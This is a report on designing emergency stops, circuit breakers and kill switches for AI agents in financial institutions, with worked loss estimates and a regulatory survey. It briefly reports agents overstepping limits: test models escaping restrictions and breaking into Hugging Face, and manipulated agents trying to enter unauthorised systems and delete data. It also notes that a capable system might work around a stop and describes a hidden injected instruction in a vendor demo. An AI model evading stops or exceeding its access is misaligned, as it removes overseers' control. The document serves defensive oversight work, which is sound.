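# Emergency Stops and Circuit Breakers for AI Agents in Financial Institutions

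## What AI agents do in a bank and what it means to stop one

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools. A tool is a function or service the agent can call to read or change something, such as a customer database or a payments interface. Banks, insurers and brokers now run agents on work that moves money and alters records, often with nobody reviewing each step. An emergency stop prevents an agent from acting any further. A person can give the command to stop, or an automatic control called a circuit breaker can block further action when a set condition occurs.

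Unlike earlier chatbots, AI agents carry out work themselves. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy paper on managing the risks of AI models in finance, illustrates the difference with a search for high-risk transactions. An assistant asked for a database query to find them returns the query for a person to run. An agent told to find and flag yesterday's high-risk transactions writes the query, runs it on the live system and updates the records itself. By mid-2025, the US bank BNY was already using an agent to validate payment instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*.

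### One supplier payment, step by step

A hypothetical bank has 400 agents, 40 of which release payments to suppliers. Each of the 40 can release up to 6 payments a minute. The average payment is £5,000, and the cap on any single payment is £25,000. At full speed, with payments of average size, one agent sends £30,000 a minute, and all 40 together send 240 payments a minute, worth £1.2 million.

An invoice for £4,800 reaches the invented bank's accounts system. The system adds a job to the task queue, which is the stored list of jobs waiting for agents. The queue also holds retries of failed jobs and work scheduled for later, so it can refill without any new requests.

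One of the forty payment agents takes the job. An ordinary program sends the language model a text containing the goal (settle this invoice), the bank's instructions and a description of the available tools. The model can only reply with text. Its reply names a tool and the inputs for it, for instance to look up the purchase order behind the invoice. The program passes the request to that tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. After several rounds, the model replies with a request to release £4,800 to the supplier's account.

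Each request has to pass the tool gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent where the bank can refuse any tool call. The gateway checks the agent's credential, the key or token that proves to another system what the agent may do. It also checks whether the bank's rules allow this agent to release payments and whether the amount is within £25,000. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes a commercial version of such a checkpoint, with rules that allow a tool call, deny it, or hold it until a person confirms. An administrator can deny a dangerous tool everywhere, or give a single agent access that others lack.

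If the request passes, the payment system sends the money, and the gateway can no longer control it. If confirmation arrives in time, the agent marks the job as finished. Otherwise, the job goes back into the queue for another attempt.

Larger systems add another layer of agents. IBM Promontory distinguishes task agents, which do one thing such as fetching data or updating a record, from orchestration agents, which decide which task agents to call and in what order. It treats orchestration agents as the more serious risk because one bad decision by an orchestration agent can spread through everything downstream.

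### What a stop has to reach

The model's replies have no effect until other software carries them out. A bank can therefore stop an agent by closing the gateway that passes the model's requests to that software, even if the model keeps sending them.

An agent's work sits in several places at once. If the invented bank switched off only the model, it would still have a full queue, live credentials and payments under way. Even the credentials take several steps to disable. Okta, which sells login and identity software, tells customers to disable an agent in three places: the agent's own record, the linked application and the server that issues its authorisations. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but those it already holds remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, describes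 control over agents as divided among many actors, so that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) likewise says that no single switch stops an agent.

Some work may also be in flight when someone orders a stop, meaning that it has started but not finished. For example, a payment instruction may have left the gateway but not yet appeared in the accounts. The aim of a stop is to reach a safe state, in which no agent can act and the bank knows the status of every unfinished job.

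It will not always be obvious that an agent needs to be stopped. IBM Promontory warns that agent failures may look like plausible but wrong actions, with no outage to draw attention to them. A manual stop is a poor defence against errors that resemble normal business, which is one reason to have breakers triggered by measurements.

### Three kinds of stop

A global halt, also called a global hard stop or a kill switch, is one command that withdraws all agents' tool permissions and freezes their task queues. It is for faults that many agents share or whose source nobody has found yet. Suppose a bad overnight update puts wrong account numbers into the invented bank's supplier directory. All forty payment agents now send money to the wrong accounts, but they pay ordinary amounts at an ordinary pace and pay each invoice once, so neither a limit on one agent's spending nor a count of repeated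 attempts catches the fault. Somebody has to learn of it another way, perhaps from a supplier's phone call, and stop all the agents. Until then, up to £1.2 million a minute goes to the wrong accounts.

A per-agent breaker acts on one agent, chiefly to block a high-cost action before it happens. It needs a trigger, which is a measured condition and the threshold that trips the breaker. In the invented bank, the trigger might be the total that an agent releases within a minute, with a threshold of £100,000. If one agent drops the decimal point on a batch of £240.00 invoices, it pays £24,000 for each, which is under the £25,000 cap. Four of these payments total £96,000, so the breaker blocks a fifth in the same minute. A global halt would also end the loss, but only after a person noticed it, and it would idle 399 healthy agents. A trigger that counted repeats would miss the error, because each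 payment is for a different invoice.

An objective-based breaker monitors all work towards one objective, whichever agent or tool does it, and trips on repetition without progress. Here the objective is to settle one invoice, and progress means that the accounts system records the invoice as settled. If the payment system sends £5,000 but its confirmation goes missing, the job returns to the queue and another agent pays again. After ten rounds, the supplier has £50,000 for a £5,000 invoice. Because ten different agents have each made one ordinary payment, no per-agent limit comes close to tripping. A breaker that counts payments per invoice would trip on the second or third. A global halt would also work if someone noticed the problem, but it would disrupt the work of all 400 agents over one invoice.

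Loops like this can occur without a lost message. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, describe a hypothetical case in which a reconciliation agent and a settlement agent keep re-triggering each other, overloading the queues behind them and delaying trade settlement across several desks. The mechanism is plausible because each agent may be following its instructions exactly, so inspecting either one alone would reveal no fault.

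All these controls belong outside the agent. A model may fail to follow a spending limit that exists only as text in its instructions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to enforce cost limits outside the agent's control loop and to set them per cycle, per task and per day, so that one limit catches spending that another misses.

### Where the ideas come from

Emergency stops are much older than software. Perez follows their legal history through escalators, process plants and railways. In 1893, the US Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains so that the engineer could control the speed. An escalator is the easy case, since the hazard is visible and anyone may press the button. A process plant has to shut down in sequence, and stopping one train affects others on the network. Perez places AI agents at the hard end of this range, partly because a capable system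 might also work around a stop.

Finance has two precedents of its own. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices fall past a set threshold. Economists still disagree about how well these pauses work. Trading firms also have kill switches, which cancel a firm's outstanding orders and block new ones. Advocates of kill switches usually cite Knight Capital, a high-frequency trading firm that accidentally reactivated old code during a software deployment in August 2012 and lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, makes a similar argument about agents in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. He says a traditional model may make a bad prediction, whereas an agent may take a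 bad action and then a thousand more within 20 seconds.

The software circuit breaker has a separate history. Michael Nygard described it in his 2007 book *Release It!*, borrowing the name from the device that protects household wiring. His problem was a program that keeps calling a service which has stopped responding, until the waiting calls bring the program down as well. The breaker sits between the two and has three states:

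- Closed is the normal state. As in an electrical circuit, closed means that current flows: calls go through, and the breaker counts the failures.
- Open follows when the failures pass a threshold. The breaker now refuses every call at once, without trying the service, for a set period.
- Half-open comes after that period. The breaker lets a trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes; if it fails, the breaker opens again.

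The half-open state needs care even in ordinary software. *Circuit Breakers for AI Agents That Touch Real Systems*, a developer's blog post by negiadventures, recommends making only a few trial calls, so that testing a recovering service does not flood it with traffic.

Nygard's breaker reacts to failed calls, but most of an agent's harmful calls succeed, as when the payment system correctly processes a payment to the wrong person. A breaker that counted technical errors would have stayed closed through all three of the invented bank's mishaps, so the bank has to measure something else, such as money released or attempts per invoice. Trial calls are also more dangerous when the trial is a real payment of up to £25,000. TokenOps, a Microsoft method for capping what agents spend on computing, is stricter than Nygard's design. Once its breaker trips for a particular run of an agent, the software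 refuses every later call on that run.

Recent research combines the financial and software versions of the circuit breaker. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered breakers, from limits on how often particular fast-moving agents may call a service to a pause on all non-essential agent activity. Operation resumes after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also suggests tiered breakers and compares them to those on stock markets. Both papers address marketplaces where many parties' agents deal with one another. A single bank has an easier task because it controls its own gateway and queues.

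### Unsettled names

No common standard uses the names "global halt", "per-agent breaker" and "objective-based breaker", and it seems impossible to identify who first proposed the three together. *AI Agent Kill Switches*, an undated page from the marketing consultancy The Pedowitz Group, has the closest wording to "global halt". It recommends a "global hard stop" that revokes tool permissions, halts queued jobs and locks software release pipelines, all within seconds. There is no evidence that the phrase originated there.

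Vendors use the same terms for different controls, sometimes within one company. Fortune (2026) reported a stage demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which a single button revoked an agent's permissions after a hidden instruction had told the agent to set shipping charges to $1. The company's chief executive called this "the kill switch". ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* uses the same name for an automatic feature that disables an agent when the same record triggers the same agent objective more than a set number of times in 24 hours. Of these products, this feature is the closest to an objective-based breaker, but its purpose is to avoid wasted usage charges, and it counts activations without checking whether the work has progressed.

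Okta also uses the term "kill switch", for disabling one agent by hand, with no automatic trigger. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a "global" hard stop that ends one entire agent and a circuit breaker that stops only the malfunctioning part of it. A bank that chooses a product by its label could easily get a stop with the wrong scope. The bank should ask which agents the control reaches, whether it also freezes queued work, and what triggers it.

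### What banks do now

Public evidence on banks' own stops is incomplete. In a consultation response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorganChase listed circuit breakers and human override among its practices for governing agents. American Banker, however, reported that 72% of banks had no kill switches for their AI models. The figure is self-reported and covers AI models in general, so the share without a stop for agents could be higher or lower.

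Stops are also rare outside banking. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity for agentic systems and a legal or institutional element for economic harms. Two language models coded the incidents using a protocol fixed in advance, so the percentages are best treated as estimates.

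The most detailed account of current practice is a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times. It describes several large and mid-sized US banks tightening controls on their own agents after OpenAI models under test escaped their restrictions in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No bank had suffered such an incident. The report relies on unnamed sources, one to four for each claim, and the banks' measures are hard to verify from outside.

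Four sources said that banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a malfunctioning or compromised agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. A bank that is reviewing a kill switch may not yet have one that works. Identifying the processes matters because they can keep running after the agent has stopped.

Other measures were further along. According to one source, banks were limiting how long agents can work and keeping passwords and records out of their reach. Investigators use the log of an agent's actions to reconstruct an incident, and an agent with access to that log could alter it. Two sources described tighter limits on agents' credentials and on the systems they may use. One said that banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, since shutting down an agent can disrupt its work. A bank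 without such backups has a strong reason to hesitate before stopping an agent.

The measures described in the Hindustan Times account cover at most two of the three kinds of stop. The kill switches under review could serve as a global halt if they reached every agent and the queues. Limits on running time and workload are simple per-agent breakers. The account describes no objective-based breaker, and a time limit on each agent would not have caught the ten payments for one invoice, because each of the ten agents spent only a few moments on it.

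## What laws and supervisors require, and who may order a stop

Most of the law on stopping software in finance concerns trading. Few binding rules are written specifically for agents that pay suppliers, so a bank using such agents has to decide for itself who may stop them.

Official statements also differ in how binding they are. A firm must comply with a law. Guidance describes what a supervisor or an international body regards as good practice, and a firm may depart from it with good reason. An examiner's question about how a bank would shut down an agent creates no duty by itself, but if the bank has no good answer, the supervisor may record a weakness and require the bank to fix it.

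### Binding duties

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, and a bank that builds its own agent counts as one. Under Article 26, any firm that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The firm must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

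The Act's "high-risk" category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or screen job applicants, but not agents that pay supplier invoices. The invented bank's forty payment agents fall outside Article 14, even though they can send out £1.2 million a minute, because the Act classifies systems mainly by the harm they could do to people.

The duty does not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Perez also points out that the wording does not specify who may stop the system and when, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

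The rules for trading are older and more exact. Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, on algorithmic trading, requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that record, it could not cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place. Under Article 2, compliance staff must at all times either have access to the kill functionality or be in direct contact with someone who does.

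In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to a market to block certain orders before they reach it. These are orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch, and its checks are closer to per-agent breakers. The SEC enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which agreed in 2013 to pay $12 million over its runaway trading in 2012.

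Both trading rules apply only to agents that trade. If the invented bank used an agent to buy and sell bonds on an EU trading venue, Article 12 would apply to the agent's orders. The bank's supplier-payment agents could do just as much damage in an hour, but no equivalent rule would cover them.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does cover AI agents, at least in a bank's EU business. It has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025 and covers their computer systems whatever the systems do. Article 9 requires firms to design their network connections so that they can be "instantaneously severed or segmented" to prevent contagion. The provision is aimed at cyberattacks and is a crude way to stop an agent. Cutting a connection may also cut off the staff who need to investigate. It leaves the task queue full, so work may resume as soon as the connection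 returns. A bank could comply with Article 9 and still have no global halt, though it would be closer to one if its payment agents were on their own network segment.

The UK financial regulators' operational resilience rules require larger firms to identify their important business services, set the longest tolerable disruption to each, and stay within that limit. An out-of-control agent could push a service past the limit, and so could a long halt without a backup process.

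### Guidance on halting and approval

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) cannot bind banks, although its members include national authorities that can. On 15 October 2026, it published the final version of its twelve practices for adopting AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them and notes that they are voluntary. In one case study, a large life insurer's testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An insurer can use these results to decide which permissions to withdraw first.

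The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), listed the kill switch among the common forms of human oversight. It defined the term to cover anything from a complete shutdown, such as disabling algorithmic trading, to a gradual transition in which people take over from the system. The draft set no time limit, so a bank could meet the description with a procedure that takes an hour. In that time, the invented bank running at full speed would let out £72 million.

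It was more specific about agents that handle money, suggesting that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. It also suggested giving agents no access to payment systems, so that a person executes each payment.

Both ideas have limits. If the invented bank required two people to approve any payment above £10,000, that rule would catch the agent that misread £240 invoices as £24,000 at its first payment. But the ten payments of £5,000 for one invoice would all pass, and so would ordinary payments to wrong account numbers. Having a person execute every payment might catch some of those. But if each check took 30 seconds, the bank would need 120 people working without a break to keep up with 240 payments a minute, and people who approve at that pace soon stop reading. The draft acknowledged this danger and advised firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve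 whatever an agent recommends.

The final version went further on approval. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. These triggers are narrower than those of a circuit breaker because they hold up one action while the agent continues with everything else. They also work only on actions that someone foresaw as risky.

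The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their staff procedures to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A bank that tells an agent to stop cannot count on it to finish safely, hand over its notes and leave related work alone, as a manager would expect of an employee.

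The controls a bank first chose for an agent can also become inadequate as the agent changes. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. An agent that only drafted supplier emails when the bank assessed it poses a different risk once someone connects it to the payments interface. Whenever an agent's tools change, the bank should review who can stop it.

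National guidance covers stops in less detail. US banking regulators revised their model risk guidance in April 2026, and the new text excludes generative and agentic AI, so a US bank cannot rely on it to show that its agents are under control. The bank still has a general duty to operate safely and soundly, and an examiner could ask about shutdown on that basis.

In October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervisory work, contact with industry and testing programmes. *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the examples are illustrative and cover agentic AI. They also apply to tools that a firm buys from a supplier, and each firm remains responsible for responding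 proportionately to its own uses of AI. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore opened a consultation on guidelines for managing AI risk that would cover agents.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed market-wide stops in a speech in June 2026. Such a stop would interrupt activity across many firms at once, as stock-market circuit breakers do. It would not freeze one bank's task queue or withdraw its agents' credentials, so a bank whose agents are paying the wrong suppliers needs its own way to stop them.

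### The case for proportionate controls

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, dated 22 July 2026 and written before the FSB settled its final text, supports the FSB's general approach but argues against reading it as a uniform set of controls for every agent. Because agents differ in what they can do, which systems they can reach, how independently they work and how much harm they could cause, the bank wants each firm to assess the risk of each use and choose its controls accordingly. It adds that many of the practices are new and not yet applied consistently across firms, so a fixed technical requirement could soon be out of date.

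The letter says that a firm should decide when an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or defer to a person by considering the action's consequences, whether it can be reversed, how sensitive it is and whom it affects outside the firm. Some actions would be forbidden, and others would need one or two approvals. Firms should also consider keeping the ability to halt, suspend, constrain or override an agent, or to revoke its access, in proportion to the risk.

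JPMorgan Chase's argument for flexible guidance is a good one on thresholds, although the company has an obvious interest in it, since it would have to comply with anything stricter. In the invented bank, 360 of the 400 agents do not release supplier payments. A limit of £100,000 a minute would have no effect on an agent that summarises complaints, and requiring two people to approve each summary would waste their time.

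The argument is weaker for the basic ability to stop an agent. A bank usually orders a global halt when it does not know which agents are at fault, and its earlier risk ratings may have contributed to the problem. If the bank had left the 100 agents it rated lowest-risk out of the halt to save money, staff would have to confirm during the emergency that none of them was involved. It seems better to make every agent stoppable and to vary the triggers, approvals and restart checks according to risk. The letter neither rules this out nor recommends it.

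Proportionality also depends on information that a bank may not have. In its letter, JPMorgan Chase says that when another company supplies the agent, a bank's controls may depend on what that company reveals and makes technically possible. It asks policymakers to expect baseline controls and adequate transparency from suppliers. Until policymakers do, a bank has to obtain these by contract. The most important term is the bank's own right to stop the agent at any hour, without first opening a support request.

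### What the rules leave out

Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully specified how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. A bank that copied the law's wording into its own policy would therefore lack the instructions its staff most need during an incident.

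Perez finds that the United States has no federal regime for stopping AI. The executive order on frontier AI signed in June 2026 does not specify who may order a deployment halted. State AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, will have no legal force unless it is enacted.

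His incident data suggest why authority deserves as much attention as engineering. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic harms and mostly technical for agentic systems. A bank's payment agent belongs to both groups, so the bank needs a stop switch that works and people who feel entitled to use it.

He found no stop in roughly 80% of incidents, but the true share of faults that people stop in time is probably higher than 20%. A collection of harms leaves out most of the cases in which somebody stopped the system early, because there was little harm to report. The incidents also involve many kinds of AI in many industries, so the percentages are not an estimate for banks.

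The best-known figure for banks, the 72% in American Banker's headline, needs similar care. It comes from a survey of 230 bankers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. The 72% combines the 34% who named kill-switch protocols as their weakest area with those who named failure reporting. Neither percentage is the share of banks without a kill switch, because a bank may have one and still rate it as its weakest control, while a bank without one may worry more about something else. The survey does support a more modest finding than the headline, that many bankers doubt their arrangements.

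### Stops ordered from outside

Some stops are beyond a bank's control. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to two of its most capable models for all foreign nationals. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing the company's safeguards had prompted the order. After Anthropic trained a filter against that method, access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

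A bank running its agents on one of those models could have lost the agents for almost three weeks, with no say in the decision. Losing the model would not have emptied the bank's queues or disabled the agents' credentials, so it needs the same procedure for reaching a safe state whether the stop comes from inside or outside the bank.

The order in this episode was narrow, but Anthropic had to stop everyone because it could not separate one group of users from another. Similarly, if the invented bank cannot tell its 40 payment agents from the other 360, it will have to halt all 400 whenever it suspects a payment fault. Staff will be slower to order a stop of that size, so being able to halt a single business line makes a prompt stop more likely.

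Financial supervisors can also intervene, using general powers that long predate AI agents. US banking regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and UK regulators can restrict what a firm is allowed to do. Only the bank itself can order a stop within seconds, because supervisors' orders take effect after correspondence and legal drafting, by which time the forty payment agents could have emptied the account.

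### Who may stop what

The FSB's June draft describes effective oversight as people having the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests recording who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, and having staff who did not help design the system monitor it once it is live, since they are likely to be more objective. JPMorgan Chase similarly asks for a named person to be accountable for each agent, and distinguishes this from oversight. The accountable person answers for the agent's approved use and controls. Someone else may be monitoring the agent when it fails, and that person needs the power to stop it.

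These principles do not say how far each person's power should reach. One workable arrangement for the invented bank would be the following.

| What stops | Who may order it alone | Who must agree to a restart |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its named owner, or any member of staff who works with its output | The owner and a person from another team |
| One business line, such as all 40 payment agents | The line's duty manager or the bank's duty incident manager | The head of the line and a risk officer |
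| All 400 agents | The duty incident manager or the duty security officer | A senior technology executive and a senior risk executive |

Many employees have the authority to stop a single agent because the person most likely to notice a fault may be a junior clerk who sees the same invoice twice. A mistaken stop idles one agent out of 400, but a mistaken global halt affects customers and may cause the bank to miss payment deadlines, so fewer people have the authority to order one. The clerk still needs a direct telephone line to one of them. Neither duty officer should have to consult an executive before ordering a global halt.

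People who are authorised to order a stop may not do so. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026, in which a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them was allowed to. He died ten days later. A bank employee may also hesitate to halt the payment agents for fear of being blamed if nothing was wrong. The bank should state in writing, in advance, that it will not penalise a false halt ordered in good faith, and managers should keep to this when the first one happens.

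Automatic breakers need an owner too, because whoever sets a breaker's threshold decides in advance when it will trip. Raising the invented bank's limit from £100,000 a minute to £1 million would permit ten times the loss, with no visible change in how the agents behave. The bank should therefore require two people to raise a threshold or switch off a breaker, but let one person lower a threshold.

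### One person to stop, two to restart

The two decisions are treated differently because of the harm a delay can do. Suppose the duty incident manager suspects that the supplier directory contains wrong account numbers. If the manager is right but needs a second signature that takes five minutes to obtain, the agents could make another 1,200 payments, worth £6 million, to the wrong accounts. If the manager stops the agents alone and is mistaken, the same 1,200 payments would leave five minutes late.

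At a restart, unlike a stop, waiting does less harm than acting too soon. Waiting five minutes for a second person delays some payments a little longer, while restarting with the directory still wrong sends out another £1.2 million a minute. The first person may be too confident in the repair, or under pressure from managers who want the service back. The second person should check the evidence that the fault has gone, and should come from a different team, because two colleagues who share a manager and a deadline offer little more protection than one.

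A false halt can also do harm, because some payments have a fixed deadline and a late one may put the bank in breach of its obligations. The remedy is to narrow the stop where possible and have people ready to send urgent payments. Requiring a second signature to order a stop would be a poor remedy, since it would also delay justified stops.

Letting one person halt 400 agents also creates a security risk, because an attacker who steals that person's login can do the same, and can repeat it after every restart. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring a physical security key for a global halt, recording each use and alerting the other duty officer at once. An attacker who can start the agents is more dangerous than one who can only stop them, which is another reason to guard the restart more closely.

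The owner of a low-risk agent could restart it alone, for example when an agent that summarises complaints stops because a file was missing. Requiring two signatures for every such restart would teach people to sign without looking. The bank might reserve the two-person rule for agents that can move money, change records or give other agents work, and for every restart after a business-line or global halt.

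### Nights and weekends

Agents also run outside office hours. If the invented bank's offices are open from nine to six on weekdays, they are open for 45 of the week's 168 hours. For the other 73% of the week, the arrangements in the table above work only if someone listed there is awake, reachable and able to log in.

The bank therefore needs a duty roster for each row, with a deputy who takes over if the first person does not answer within a set time. Everyone on the roster needs access to the stop control from home and should use it in a practice run before their first shift. The roster should name roles that staff fill in turn, because a policy that names one executive fails when that executive is on a flight. The EU's trading rule sets a useful standard by requiring that compliance staff can reach the kill functionality at all times.

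Restarts can usually wait until morning. If a fault stops the payment agents at 2 a.m., most suppliers will not notice before 9 a.m., and the two approvers will judge the evidence better after a night's sleep. For services with overnight deadlines, the bank should keep a second approver on call.

The bank can also restrict its agents more at times when staff react more slowly. Suppose that a duty manager needs 15 minutes at night to wake, read the alert and order a stop. All forty payment agents, running at full speed, could send out £18 million in that time. If the bank ran only ten of them overnight, they could send out £4.5 million, and the supplier invoices could wait until morning.

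## Working out how fast the stop must be

To estimate what a fault could cost, a bank has to measure the stopping time, which runs from the first faulty action to the last effect that the stop fails to prevent. This is longer than the 15 minutes that a duty manager needs at night to order a stop after an alert, because the agents may have been paying the wrong accounts for some time before the alert and they carry on briefly after the order.

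### The four parts of stopping time

Suppose again that an overnight update has put wrong account numbers into the invented bank's supplier directory. The stopping time then divides into four parts:

- Detection lasts from the first payment to a wrong account until a person or an automatic control picks up a sign of trouble.
- Decision lasts from that sign until someone orders a halt. It includes waking up, reading the alert, looking for the cause and wondering whether the alert is real.
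- Propagation lasts from the order until the last agent loses the ability to act, because the order has to reach the gateway and every system that accepts the agents' credentials.
- Completion of work in flight lasts until every payment that left before the gateway closed has either settled or failed.

An automatic breaker can cut the time for detection and decision to a fraction of a second, because the bank chose the measurement and the threshold in advance. People take longer, even when the sign is obvious. In the escalator accident that Perez describes, the hazard was in plain sight, so almost all of the delay of more than twenty minutes was decision time.

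### A basic estimate of the loss

The basic estimate is a multiplication:

loss ≈ rate of harm × stopping time

The invented bank's payment agents send out £1.2 million a minute, or £20,000 a second. When every payment goes to a wrong account, that is also the rate of harm. A stopping time of 5 seconds then exposes £100,000, and one of 5 minutes exposes £6 million.

If every payment is at the £25,000 cap, the rate is five times higher, at £6 million a minute. That exposes £500,000 in five seconds and £30 million in five minutes. The average payment is the better guide to exposure from a fault like the corrupted directory, which leaves the amounts unchanged. If a fault changes the amounts, or an attacker takes control of the agents and so would choose the largest payment allowed, the cap is more useful.

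The table below divides a five-minute stop into its parts. The times are invented, like the bank.

| Part of stopping time | Duration | Exposure at £5,000 a payment | Exposure at £25,000 a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 180 seconds | £3.6 million | £18 million |
| Decision | 90 seconds | £1.8 million | £9 million |
| Propagation | 20 seconds | £0.4 million | £2 million |
| Completion of work in flight | 10 seconds | £0.2 million | £1 million |
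| Total | 300 seconds | £6 million | £30 million |

With payments of average size, cutting propagation from 20 seconds to 2 would save £360,000, while noticing the fault in half the time would save £1.8 million. This bank should therefore improve its monitoring before it buys a faster switch. Once an automatic breaker handles detection and decision in, say, one second, the speed of the switch becomes the priority, because propagation then accounts for £400,000 of the £420,000 that leaves before the gateway closes.

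The figure for completion is cautious. A payment that has left the gateway already counts towards the loss, so the ten seconds it takes to settle add nothing to it. For single payments, the five-minute estimate is therefore about £200,000 too high. Completion does add to the loss when one action keeps causing others. For instance, if an agent has submitted a file of 500 payments, the payment system may keep releasing them after the gateway has closed.

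The bank can also start from the most it is willing to lose in one incident and work out how quickly it must stop the agent. If that limit is £1 million, dividing it by the rate of loss gives a maximum stopping time of 50 seconds for average payments and 10 seconds for payments at the cap. A person who must notice the fault, reach a duty officer and explain the problem will not manage that in 10 seconds, and probably not in 50, so the bank needs an automatic breaker.

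If the bank cannot shorten the stopping time enough, it can lower the payment rate. Perez makes the same point about railways, where a regulator cannot change the physics of braking but can limit a train's speed or require more distance between trains. With only the ten agents suggested for overnight work, the invented bank's longest acceptable stopping time would rise to 200 seconds for average payments and 40 seconds for payments at the cap.

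### What the estimate leaves out

The bank may recover some of the money. If it recovers 60% of the £6 million that left in five minutes, its final loss is £2.4 million. But it should not rely on recovery when it sets a target stopping time, because the recipients may have moved or spent the money by the time the bank asks for it.

The loss is also limited because the agents can pay only what is in the queue. If the invented bank has 20,000 invoices due one day, averaging £5,000 each, the directory fault can misdirect at most £100 million of that day's payments, however long it lasts. This limit no longer holds if a fault puts finished jobs back into the queue, which can happen when confirmations go missing.

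Harm to customers can rise sharply when a delay causes a missed deadline. A supplier may not notice a payment that is an hour late, but may suffer serious harm if a two-day delay makes it miss its own payroll. A bank needs to estimate this kind of harm separately, starting from the deadlines its customers and suppliers depend on.

The estimate also assumes a steady stream of small harms, so it is not useful when an agent takes one disastrous action and the whole loss occurs at once.

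### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of looking for the cause

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 involved ordinary trading software without a language model, but its staff faced the same choice that a bank's staff would face if its AI agents malfunctioned. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings the firm neither admitted nor denied.

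Knight used a program called a router to split large customer orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the last days of July, Knight updated the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update had given a new meaning to a setting that used to activate this code, so when orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old code ran.

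When the code was in regular use, it counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was full. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the code. The server therefore kept sending orders for shares that the customer already had. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were full, but it did not send this information to the router. The invented bank's software similarly makes ten payments for one invoice because it has no record that the invoice has already been paid.

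The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of faulty trading.

Knight could have detected the fault before trading opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and an error in the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and its figures became inaccurate at high volumes.

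Staff saw the positions at the opening, so most of the 45 minutes was decision time. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers also held the old code, and incoming orders now activated it there too, which increased the rate of harm.

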